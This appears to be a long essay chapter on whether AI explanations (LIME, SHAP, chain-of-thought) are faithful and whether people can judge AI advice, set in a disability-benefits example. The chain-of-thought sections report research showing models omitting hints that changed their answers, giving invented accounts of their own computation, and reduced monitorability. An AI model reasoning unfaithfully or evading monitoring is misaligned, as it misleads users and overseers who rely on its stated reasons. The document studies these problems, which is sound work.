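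A faithful explanation reports what produced an output. An after-the-fact explanation comes from a separate process, so it may not be faithful. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, describe a complete explanation of a neural network. Once developers stop training the network, the same input always gives the same output, and an engineer could write down every weight that turns one into the other. Hardly anyone could make sense of this account, so developers simplify it, and a simplification can leave out something that mattered.

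### Two ways to make a list of factors

Ploug and Holm think the most used method is probably LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The software makes many slightly altered copies of one applicant's file, runs them through the system and records the scores. It then fits a simple formula to those scores. Each factor in the formula adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and those amounts become the list of reasons.

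Suppose the score depends only on how often someone went to hospital last year. The score rises with the first few visits but falls when there are very many, perhaps because past claimants with ten visits were often recovering from an operation. Our applicant went once and scored 20 per cent, while another went nine times and scored 36 per cent.

| Hospital visits | System's score | Line fitted to our applicant | Line fitted to the other applicant |
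|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 90 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 84 |
| 2 | 29 | 30 | 78 |
| 8 | 41 | 90 | 42 |
| 9 | 36 | 100 | 36 |
| 10 | 29 | 110 | 30 |

The line for our applicant rises by ten points a visit and is accurate to within a point for zero, one or two visits. It is useless for the other applicant, because it gives her a score of 100 per cent and implies that a tenth visit would have raised her score, when it would have lowered it by seven points. Babic and colleagues give the geometrical reason that a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere.

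They conclude that LIME only rationalises a prediction. That is fair if the agency presents the line as the system's reasoning, because the system never used a line. But the line correctly shows that one more visit would have raised our applicant's score by about ten points. A well-fitted list can show how an output would respond to small changes in one file, but not how the system produced that output. Somebody has to check the fit for each applicant, and one applicant's list shouldn't be given to another. Ploug and Holm describe most such explanations as general accounts of what a system relies on, rather than explanations of one case. For LIME, the description by Babic and colleagues seems more accurate, because the software fits a new formula around each case.

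SHAP, the other leading method, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a shared result among the people who produced it. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with Alice and Bob, who share a taxi that costs 20 dollars. If Alice calls it, her ride costs 10 dollars and adding Bob costs another 10. If Bob calls it, his ride costs 15 dollars and adding Alice costs another 5. Each person's share is the average of what they add in the two cases, so Alice pays 7.50 dollars and Bob pays 12.50.

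SHAP calculates how much each factor in a file changes the score, averaged over every order in which the factors could be considered. Suppose the average claim scores 50 per cent, and an applicant scores 20 because he has made few hospital visits and has a part-time job. If the software considers the visits first, they lower the score by 20 points and the job then lowers it by 10. If it considers the job first, each lowers the score by 15. SHAP therefore assigns 17.5 points to the visits and 12.5 to the job.

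These shares add up to the right total, but the system never subtracted 12.5 points for the job. An applicant might also conclude from them that he would have scored 32.5 without the job, when he would have scored 30. With 20 factors there are over a million combinations to try, so the software usually estimates the shares.

### Planting a hint

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they give an answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, count these steps as a faithful explanation only if they identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how those factors led to the answer. The steps needn't record every calculation, but changing them should affect the answer.

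Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers could directly compare a model's stated reasons with the process that produced its answer. Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a stored pattern for adding numbers of about that size with a separate calculation. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its explanation was the method children learn at school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method is a good way to show that the sum is right, but the model hadn't used it.

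Tracing of this kind is slow and hard to apply to the largest models, so most researchers test the written reasoning from outside:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

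A benefits agency could run a similar test by adding a note to a file saying that a previous officer thought the claim was weak. If the advice changes from approval to refusal and the letter doesn't mention the note, the letter has left out something that changed the advice.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they arranged the example questions in the prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for the new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. According to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave reasons for whichever option the model had picked.

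Those models are long out of date, and neither was trained, as newer "reasoning models" are, to work through problems at length. Anthropic tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so an officer can't take a long, detailed letter as a sign of candour.

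### Newer measurements

In *Lie to Me*, a single-author preprint, Young (2026) applied the test to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and a judging model classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 70 per cent of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 40 to 90 per cent and varied little with model size.

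The kind of hint mattered more. The reasoning acknowledged the hint 79 per cent of the time when it was an answer key that someone had supposedly obtained without permission, 54 per cent when it was the professor's opinion, and 36 per cent when the prompt claimed that the model had given the hinted answer in an earlier conversation. The two hints acknowledged less often are more like what a benefits agency's claim files contain, such as earlier decisions and other people's opinions.

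These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75 per cent, almost twice Anthropic's. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judging model counted more statements as acknowledgements. Classifying the same 10,276 cases by a second method raised the overall figure from 70 to 83 per cent. Some switches may also be accidental. Only 650 of 5,976 answers changed when the hint was the claim about an earlier conversation. If models would have switched to the hinted option 3 per cent of the time anyway, about 180 of those 650 changes would be accidental, and there would have been no influence to acknowledge in those cases.

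Young searched both the models' reasoning and the final answers that users see for words connected with the hint. The words appeared in about 88 per cent of the reasoning but only 29 per cent of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young describes the models as suppressing what they had recognised, but the difference may arise only because final answers to multiple-choice questions are often short and leave most things out. Either way, the letter corresponds to the final answer, so an applicant who receives only the letter may be missing an influence that was plain in the system's reasoning.

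Less public evidence is available about the most capable models. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic's audits still find some unfaithful reasoning, although results are improving in its more powerful models. Developers also measure monitorability, or how well someone reading a model's reasoning can detect misbehaviour. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI stated in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", though OpenAI's evidence that the model could evade monitoring came largely from tests that instructed it to do so.

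### When leaving something out is not the same as being wrong

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think researchers have read too much into these tests. Reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false, and any short account of a large computation has to omit something. They repeated the hint test on three small models and, like earlier researchers, found that the reasoning left the hint out in at least 80 per cent of cases. When they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, the answer changed more than 20 per cent of the time in many of their settings, and 60 per cent of the time in one. Where the answer changed, the written steps had affected it even though they didn't mention the hint.

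They also asked the models each question many times. With the professor's opinion as the hint, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts for about 90 per cent of questions. The other two models did so for fewer than 50 per cent, and repeated attempts hardly helped with the other two kinds of hint. Even the best result wouldn't help the applicant much, because he gets only one letter. A model with only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning a hint in each attempt would still mention it at least once in 16 independent attempts about 89 per cent of the time.

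Zaman and Srivastava's most useful finding for the benefits case is that a hint can affect the output by changing the stated reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentions the hint. Suppose the previous officer's note leads the system to interpret the doctor's report more harshly, and the letter therefore argues that resting twice while cooking is no obstacle. This argument did contribute to the advice. The applicant can dispute it, and if he wins, the advice may change. But he never learns about the note, so he can't tell the agency that the previous officer had mixed him up with someone else.

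Barez and colleagues discuss another argument in favour of written reasoning, which is that some researchers think a model needs the intermediate steps to solve hard problems, so the steps must contribute to the answer. This is plausible for a long calculation. However, Jacob Pfau and colleagues found that, after suitable training, some models could solve problems with meaningless dots in place of steps, but failed without the dots. So writing more text can help a model even if the meaning of the words doesn't contribute to the answer. On a disability claim, a model may also be able to settle on "refuse" early and then write steps to support it.

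*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Harry Mayne and colleagues, reports a more favourable result from 18 frontier models, whose explanations of themselves "help predict model behavior". An explanation can help predict behaviour and still leave out what decided a particular case. If most refusals depend on medical evidence, letters that cite medical evidence will predict most decisions, even if the system sometimes bases a decision on a stray note.

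### People also get their reasons wrong

Psychologists ran similar tests on people long before language models existed. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed many of them in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their own experiments, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned the pair's position as a reason, and when asked whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

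Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation work out a plausible reason for someone to choose as they did, rather than finding the cause by introspection. The stockings are an extreme case, however, because there was no difference in quality to report. An officer with a doctor's report in front of her has real reasons available, and the experiment doesn't show that she would be equally bad at identifying which of them led to her decision.

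In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch immediately in about 13 per cent of these trials. Including people who said afterwards that they had suspected something raised the total to about 26 per cent. Most of the rest explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall called the effect choice blindness.

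Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg found the same effect with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), so it isn't limited to questions people may not care much about, such as which of two strangers is prettier. They gave 160 people a questionnaire on a trick clipboard that reversed the meaning of two statements after the participants had rated them. When the researchers asked them to discuss their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just said. An officer could presumably defend a refusal in the same way when she had meant to approve.

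Claire Petitmengin and colleagues challenged the more pessimistic reading of these experiments in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013). They repeated the faces experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants go back over how they had decided. With this help, participants detected the switch 80 per cent of the time. So people can often recover how they made a decision with this kind of help, though few officers with forty files to get through will have had it.

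### Whether human opacity lowers the standard

Defenders of AI systems sometimes cite these experiments to argue that we should not hold machines to a higher standard than people. They say that if we accept reasons that officers made up, it would be unfair to reject a letter because a machine made up its reasons.

Barez and colleagues give three replies. First, in important matters we can check what people say against documents and other evidence, but many users accept an AI's written reasoning without checking it. Second, developers can train a model in a way that separates what it says from what it thinks, even by accident, and people don't usually receive such training. Third, we are allowed to inspect a model's internal workings to find out why it did something, but not to examine a person's brain in the same way.

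If the first reply means that checking makes people's self-reports accurate, it seems to me only partly right, because checking mostly tests whether the reasons are good. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because many officials have learned to write a safe reason for a decision they made on other grounds. The third shows that we are entitled to demand more of machines, but Barez and colleagues concede elsewhere that current inspection methods scale poorly to the largest models.

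 That still matters, because much of the value of human reason-giving doesn't depend on accurate self-report.

*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) sets out four purposes that reasons serve in law. Having to give reasons improves decisions, because an official who knows she must write them down decides more slowly and tends to avoid decisions she couldn't defend. Reasons also help people contest a decision, show respect for them as people who can reason, and strengthen the decision-maker's authority. The requirement improves decisions even when the official has no insight into her own mind, because she has to think again if she can't write a paragraph that would survive an appeal.

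Software that generates an explanation after the decision puts no such pressure on the system. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that explaining AI outputs to the people affected fails or is unsuitable for the first three purposes, and does well only at the fourth, making the decision-maker look authoritative. They consider this dangerous because a persuasive explanation can win acceptance for a bad decision. Their conclusion goes too far on contestation, because an applicant who learns that the system counted a job he no longer has can use that in an appeal. But they are right that a requirement to explain decisions can't make a system more careful in the way it can make an officer more careful.

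The psychological experiments therefore support Leite's point that giving a reason is largely a commitment. When the officer tells the applicant that she refused because he can cook a meal, she may be wrong about what led her to refuse, but she has committed herself to reconsidering if he shows that he can't. A system can't commit itself to anything, so its stated reasons are useful only as an accurate report of how it reached the output or as an argument that a person can check and adopt. The fact that people also confabulate doesn't make a system's report accurate.

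Accuracy still matters for people, though. If the officer refused out of spite, she will probably find another reason when the applicant disproves the first, and her commitment is worth little. The agency can test both officers and systems by taking away the stated reason and seeing whether the decision changes. To test a system, the agency can rerun it on a corrected file. To test an officer, it can ask a colleague to decide the corrected claim, or look at what she wrote before she saw the system's advice.

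### What the officer may tell the applicant

In the second version of the case, the officer refused because of the 20 per cent score, and she should tell the applicant so. She can add that separate software estimated which factors lowered it. If someone has checked that these estimates fit the scoring system, she can tell him that one more hospital visit would have raised his score by about ten points. She can't truthfully tell him that the system reasoned from his hospital visits to a refusal.

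Ploug and Holm list questions that a patient might reasonably ask a doctor who has used AI. The applicant could ask the officer most of them too, such as what the system advised, why she followed the advice, what alternatives she considered, and why his neighbour with the same symptoms got a different result. LIME and SHAP can't show which alternatives she considered, because that is a fact about her, and if she considered none, she would have to say so to answer honestly.

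In the third version, what she may say depends on what she did with the letter. If she checked it as Beth did, she can tell the applicant that these are her reasons for refusing him, that a machine drafted them, and that she will reconsider if he shows that one is wrong. Since people misjudge their own motives, she can be more confident in her promise to reconsider than in her claim that these were her reasons, though notes she made while reading the file would support both. If she signed because the system recommended refusal, she can offer the letter only as a defence of the result.

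In either case, she should not tell him that the letter explains why the system advised refusal. She could say so if the agency had tested the system with planted notes and found that its letters nearly always mentioned whatever had changed the advice. Without such tests, if he asks whether something else in his file influenced the system, she has to say she doesn't know.

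## Whether people can judge the reasons an AI system gives them

A letter that doesn't report how the system reached its advice can still help the officer if she can tell a good argument from a bad one. She needs that ability if she weighs the system's judgement alongside her own, if she vouches for the letter, or if she makes its reasons her own as Beth did. She also can't use Lange's conditions for withholding deference unless she notices when one of them applies. Researchers can test for this ability in experiments, because they know whether the advice they give people is right or wrong.

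### What good judgement would take

Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when you were wrong and it is right, and keeping your own answer when you were right and it is wrong. Someone who follows wrong advice over-relies on the system, and someone who rejects right advice under-relies on it. A person and a system achieve complementarity when they make fewer errors together than either would alone.

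People have to be quite good at judging an AI system's reasons to make more correct decisions than the system does. On the earlier figures, the officer and the system disagree about 26 claims in 100, and the system is right about 18 of those. She would get 98 claims right if she always knew which of them to believe, and about 89 if she picked the right side in two thirds of the disagreements. Getting 89 right is much better than the 80 she gets alone, but slightly worse than the 90 she would get by deferring every time.

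Many experiments have had a similar result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. Few of those systems were generative, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, with 1,955 results from 420 papers.

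They measured differences in standard deviations to compare scores from different tasks. People with AI outscored people without it by 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person would do better than about 70 per cent of unassisted people. But in the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, people working with AI scored 0.35 lower than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The 2024 figures were a gain of 0.64 and a shortfall of 0.23. For the update, AI agents searched for studies and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. They also warn that the experiments vary too much for the averages to predict the result in any particular application.

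The update found that AI helped people most on tasks where it outperformed them. These people may have judged its advice well, or they may have followed it because it was the better performer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reduced this problem by using an AI about as accurate as the participants. On three datasets, people with AI advice did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations didn't increase the benefit. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

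By contrast, the 2026 update found larger improvements over unaided people when the AI's advice came with explanations. The two findings are compatible. Suppose explanations lead the officer to follow the system in 80 per cent of disagreements instead of 50, regardless of who is right. She would get 88 claims right instead of 85, because the system is usually right, but she would also follow more of its wrong advice. The larger improvements may also have another cause, since the experiments that included explanations may have differed in other ways.

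### Following too little or too much

An agency can't assume that a more accurate system will lead to better decisions. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. After giving an answer, they saw advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. They kept their own answer in 72 per cent of disagreements, and 53.9 per cent of their final answers were right, compared with 55.5 per cent for a group without the system.

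Buijsman also describes the opposite problem. Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate, and they spent less time on the task. Experience improved the recruiters' results with the weaker system but made them worse with the stronger one.

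The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave radiologists some protection against wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The study shows how easily people come to trust a source, but it can't show how often a real product would mislead them, because the researchers made up the suggestions. Even a system that is wrong a fifth of the time would get ten suggestions in a row right about once in nine attempts.

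Besides following wrong advice, a professional may fail to act because the system didn't prompt her. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes this as an omission error. An officer would make this error if the letter left out the job the applicant had to give up and she didn't look for that information. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more when advice is harder to check. The officer may therefore check the quotation from the doctor's report but accept a claim about recovery times, even though the claim needs more scrutiny.

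People's general trust in machines seems to explain little of their willingness to defer to AI. In *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, Milella and Cabitza (2026) surveyed 610 people in Italy, mostly under 26, between 2022 and 2024. They asked, for example, who should try respondents if they were falsely accused of a crime, and whether respondents would follow a navigation system or a friend's own directions to her house. People who trusted automation more were more willing to treat AI as an authority. But the strongest correlation was 0.26, which would account for only about 7 per cent of the variation in rankings, and Milella and Cabitza call the practical implications minimal. The survey asked about imagined cases and didn't observe actual decisions. Even so, an agency probably couldn't identify the officers likely to defer to AI by asking them how much they trust computers.

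### Written reasons, right and wrong

A written argument gives people more to check than a score does, so it might help them catch errors, but early results were disappointing. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median diagnostic score was 76 per cent for physicians with access to a language model and 74 per cent for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports better results from later trials, including one by Everett and colleagues in 2026, but physicians with AI still didn't automatically outperform the AI alone.

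In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied the reasons an AI gave. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group had no help. The others received GPT-4's output, with its mistakes left in, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step argument. Radiologists who saw the argument scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without help, while the other two formats made no significant difference.

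The argument may explain only part of the step-by-step format's advantage, because GPT-4 was also right more often in that format (80 per cent of cases) than when it gave the plain diagnosis (75 per cent). When the researchers looked only at cases where every format was right or every format was wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. But that comparison leaves out the cases in which the format could matter most, and the step-by-step format still did better in another analysis that adjusted for correctness.

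For an officer who has to sign a letter, the more important result is that the correctness of GPT-4's explanation had little effect on whether the radiologists followed its diagnosis. In the plain format, they matched a wrong diagnosis 25 per cent of the time when the brief explanation was correct and 31 per cent when it was also wrong. With the list, the figures were 63 and 80 per cent. These comparisons involve few cases, and the cases differ. But if the radiologists had been judging the advice by the quality of its reasons, they should have followed it less often when the reasons were wrong.

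Perhaps they looked at the scan, decided whether the diagnosis fitted and paid little attention to the explanation. That could be good enough for the patient, who needs the right diagnosis, but it isn't good enough for the officer. If she correctly concludes from the file that the applicant doesn't qualify, then signs whatever argument comes with the advice, the reasons she sends him may be bad even though the decision is correct.

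### Evidence that looks like support

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) came closer to the officer's task in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, because their participants had to check sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines or a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer, and kept or changed their own.

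The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right ones to wrong. They adopted the model's answer 64 per cent of the time when only the model had been right, and kept their own 65 per cent of the time when only they had been right. Both rates are close to the two thirds in the benefits example. As in that example, the physicians were no more accurate than the model.

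When the model's answer was wrong, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no passage seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small. The researchers also didn't control which wrong answers came with convincing passages, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

Still, the result is a warning that a passage can concern the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is correct. An officer could make the same mistake by finding the hot meal in the doctor's report, exactly as the letter describes it, and checking no further. One meal may not show that the applicant can cook reliably. Beth did better because she also looked for signs that the doctor had seen him on an unusually good day.

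Reasons can be convincing without being good, even when every quotation in them is accurate. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Debaters often have to argue whichever side they are given, so someone can be good at debating without being good at finding the truth. The study lends some support to the worry that a system could write equally persuasive letters for right and wrong decisions, though it doesn't show that AI could talk a trained officer into misreading a file.

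It is harder to find out whether people later mistake a system's reasons for their own. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides some indirect evidence from a trial in real clinics. The researchers compared notes physicians wrote with and without a chatbot's help, and a classifier could hardly tell them apart. The researchers concluded that physicians weren't directly adopting the chatbot's text. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the physicians tended to give the same reasons, and a note doesn't record where a reason came from. A more direct test would be to give officers a letter, wait a week and ask which of its reasons they had thought of themselves.

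### Arguing with the system

If the officer doubts a letter, she could object to it and see how the system responds. This check would be useful if the system usually defended sound advice and withdrew unsound advice.

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) put 2,310 scripted challenges to 14 models. The challenges ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "You're not qualified to advise on this." The models made concessions in tone, by apologising, praising or agreeing, in 85 per cent of responses, but kept their original claim in 65 per cent. A third of the responses contained an explicit apology, and 59 per cent of those still kept the claim. An officer who reads "I apologise, you are right to question this" therefore can't assume that the system has changed its advice.

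The models also differed widely. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8 per cent of responses and a small DeepSeek model in 40 per cent. Neither figure shows good judgement by itself. About 96 per cent of the factual answers were correct to begin with, and the challenges contained no new evidence. On factual questions, the experiment therefore mostly tested whether models would keep correct answers when challenged without good reason, and much less whether they would give up wrong ones.

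The officer would need to know how often the system withdraws right advice when she objects, and how often it withdraws wrong advice. Suppose the system's advice is right on 90 files in 100, and it withdraws 15 per cent of its advice when she objects, whether right or wrong. The withdrawn advice would still have been right nine times in ten, so she would have learned nothing from the exchange. If it withdrew 60 per cent of its wrong advice and 5 per cent of its right advice, withdrawn advice would be wrong more often than right. An agency could measure the two rates by having officers challenge letters it already knows to be sound or mistaken.

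When giving legal advice, the models referred the user to another authority, such as a lawyer, in 49 per cent of responses. This may be sensible for a member of the public, but the officer is supposed to apply the rules herself. She would probably learn more from a specific objection, such as that the applicant rested twice while cooking, because she could check it against the file.

### Training and better design

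Dividing the work between people and AI may help. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when the two handled different parts of a task, the results were better than those of people alone and those of whichever performed better alone. Because this is only an association across experiments, they call for controlled tests. The benefits system, for example, could collect every passage in the file about cooking, for and against the claim, and leave the officer to decide what the passages show. Buijsman argues for a similar arrangement, in which people do more than check the AI's outputs and can explain the decision without referring to the opaque system.

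The evidence on training is mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that physicians benefit more from language models when they receive AI-literacy training or work with the model collaboratively. But Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which flawed suggestions made physicians less accurate despite such training. Knowing that language models make mistakes may not do much to help a physician recognise a mistake about a particular rash.

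When people learn how accurate a system is, they adjust how much they rely on it, but only a little. Buijsman describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which participants learned halfway through how often a system had been right. Afterwards they agreed with it about 75 per cent of the time if it had been right in 55 per cent of cases, and between 80 and 85 per cent of the time if it had been right in 80 per cent. Some of this agreement was coincidental, but participants still seem to have relied heavily on a system that was little better than chance.

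Having officers record a provisional decision before they see the letter might help an agency tell Beth from Clara. It wouldn't guarantee that officers resist bad advice. The physicians in the dermatology study recorded their own answers first and still gave up 15 of the 23 right ones when a passage seemed to support the wrong answer. But the agency would see every case in which the letter changed an officer's mind, and a second officer could review those cases.

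It would also preserve the value of agreement. On the earlier figures, when the officer and the system reach the same result independently, they are right 97 per cent of the time. If she reads the letter first, her agreement is weaker evidence that the result is right. Suppose she accepts 95 per cent of right letters and 65 per cent of wrong ones. When she agrees with a letter, it is right about 93 per cent of the time, not much better than the 90 per cent the system achieves without her. People who hold the total evidence view should therefore care whether she reads the file or the letter first.

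Chanda and colleagues suggest two further designs that still need testing. The system could show users whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject, and it could require an explicit check before they change their own answer.

### From a good process to one decision

Ferrario and colleagues count past complementarity as one sign that a decision process is reliable, and they think it gives an outsider such as the applicant some reason to believe the results. Measuring complementarity requires knowing the right answers, so nobody can observe it while making a decision. It can only serve as part of the process's record, alongside evidence such as the officers' training and the agency's audits.

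Ferrario and colleagues also want institutions to compare the gain from working together with the resources it takes. The gain is the number of errors the better performer would make alone, minus the number the pair makes. Suppose officers check 100 cases, spending 25 minutes on each, and reduce the system's errors from 10 to 7. The agency then spends almost 42 hours to prevent three errors, or about 14 hours per error. Ferrario and colleagues call complementarity efficient if the gain per unit of resources exceeds a threshold, which the institution has to choose and justify. They advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement, because agencies would then aim for that one measure and neglect the rest of the process.

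This is a reasonable way to compare procedures, but it counts only prevented errors as a benefit. Even if the checks prevented no errors, somebody at the agency would still have read the file and could answer the applicant's questions. An agency that used only this calculation might abolish the checks.

An average also can't show whether a particular officer is entitled to justify a particular refusal. In the dermatology study, 37 physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse, so an officer may judge advice much better or worse than her colleagues. A high score doesn't show that she understood the reasons either. If the system is usually right, Clara can be as accurate as Beth by signing what she receives, but only Beth could tell the applicant why two rests didn't change the result.

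The experiments still matter to the individual officer because they weaken her justification if all she can say for the letter is that she read it and found it convincing. People often find wrong advice convincing too, especially when it comes with evidence that seems to support it. Her justification is stronger if she made a check that a bad letter could have failed. If she tells the applicant that she looked for evidence of how he cooks on an ordinary day, and that she would have approved the claim if the doctor had seen him at his best, he can argue that she missed something.

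Such checks work best on questions with a factual answer. All the accuracy figures depend on an answer key, such as a confirmed diagnosis. A dispute about what "reliably" means has no answer key, so an officer can't cite a success rate for either her own judgement or the system's.

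## What courts and regulators accept as the reasons for a decision

When an applicant and an agency disagree about what "reliably" means, a court may have to settle the dispute, and judges need rules about whose reasons they may consider. These rules show how institutions divide the work of justifying decisions, but they don't prove any of the six views right, because judges and legislatures also adopt rules to save time, protect trade secrets or keep courts out of policy decisions.

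### The agency's own reasons

In the 1930s, an American utility company, Federal Water Service, began to reorganise under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). While the Commission was considering the plans, the company's managers bought shares in it. The Commission refused to let them convert those shares into shares of the new company, saying that judges had long forbidden people in positions of trust to profit like this. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1943) found that the principles judges had laid down did not support the refusal. The Commission might have been able to defend the refusal on other grounds, but it hadn't given any, so the Court sent the case back.

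The Commission refused the managers again, this time relying on its own experience of reorganisations and on the purposes of the statute. Those reasons could support the refusal, unlike the ones it gave the first time, and the Court upheld it on 23 June 1947. Ballotpedia's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* lists Felix Frankfurter, who had written the 1943 opinion, among the dissenters.

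In SEC v. Chenery Corp. (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court restated the rule that when only an agency has the power to make a decision, a court must judge that decision "solely by the grounds invoked by the agency". The court can't uphold the decision by substituting a better reason, and the agency must state its reasons clearly enough that the court doesn't have to guess. Courts also apply the rule when they review the Social Security Administration's refusals of disability benefits.

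Suppose the officer works for an American federal agency and tells the applicant only that he scored 20 per cent. He sues, and the agency's lawyer finds the mention of the hot meal in the doctor's report. On the fifth view, the meal justifies the refusal as well now as it would have when the decision was made. Under *Chenery*, the court can't uphold the refusal on that ground, because the agency didn't give it when it refused him. The rule is closest to the sixth view, because it requires the agency itself to give the reasons.

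The agency could still withdraw the refusal, consider the report and decide again. Lawson and Postell (2023), who accept the rule, cite *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) as a recent application. The government had ended a programme that shielded from deportation people brought to the United States as children. A later secretary of homeland security issued a memorandum with further reasons, but the Court would not consider them. She could either expand on the original reasons or make a new decision.

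Under the 1943 *Chenery* opinion, a court looks at the grounds disclosed in the record, which consists of documents. *Chenery* doesn't require an official to have understood those grounds. If Clara signs a letter she would have signed just as readily had it argued the opposite, the letter is still on the record and the agency can defend it.

Courts apply a stricter rule to agencies than to one another. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Chenery* that an appeal court must affirm a lower court's decision if the result is correct, even if the lower court gave a wrong reason. Kevin Stack points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that courts also uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated. He argues that the stricter rule for agencies reflects more than distrust of their lawyers. The difference makes sense if it depends on who has the power to decide. An appeal court can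 settle a point of law itself, so it can replace the trial judge's reasoning with its own, but it cannot make a policy choice that Congress gave to an agency.

So American law follows something like the fifth view for courts and legislatures and something like the sixth for agencies. The practice of appeal courts is therefore a poor guide to what a benefits agency has to show, although Babic and colleagues offered it as a model for justifying AI-assisted decisions.

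### Looking behind the stated reasons

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), agents at the Kansas City stockyards complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had set their fees without considering the evidence. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". Assistants could sift and analyse the evidence, but the official who made the decision had to consider it himself.

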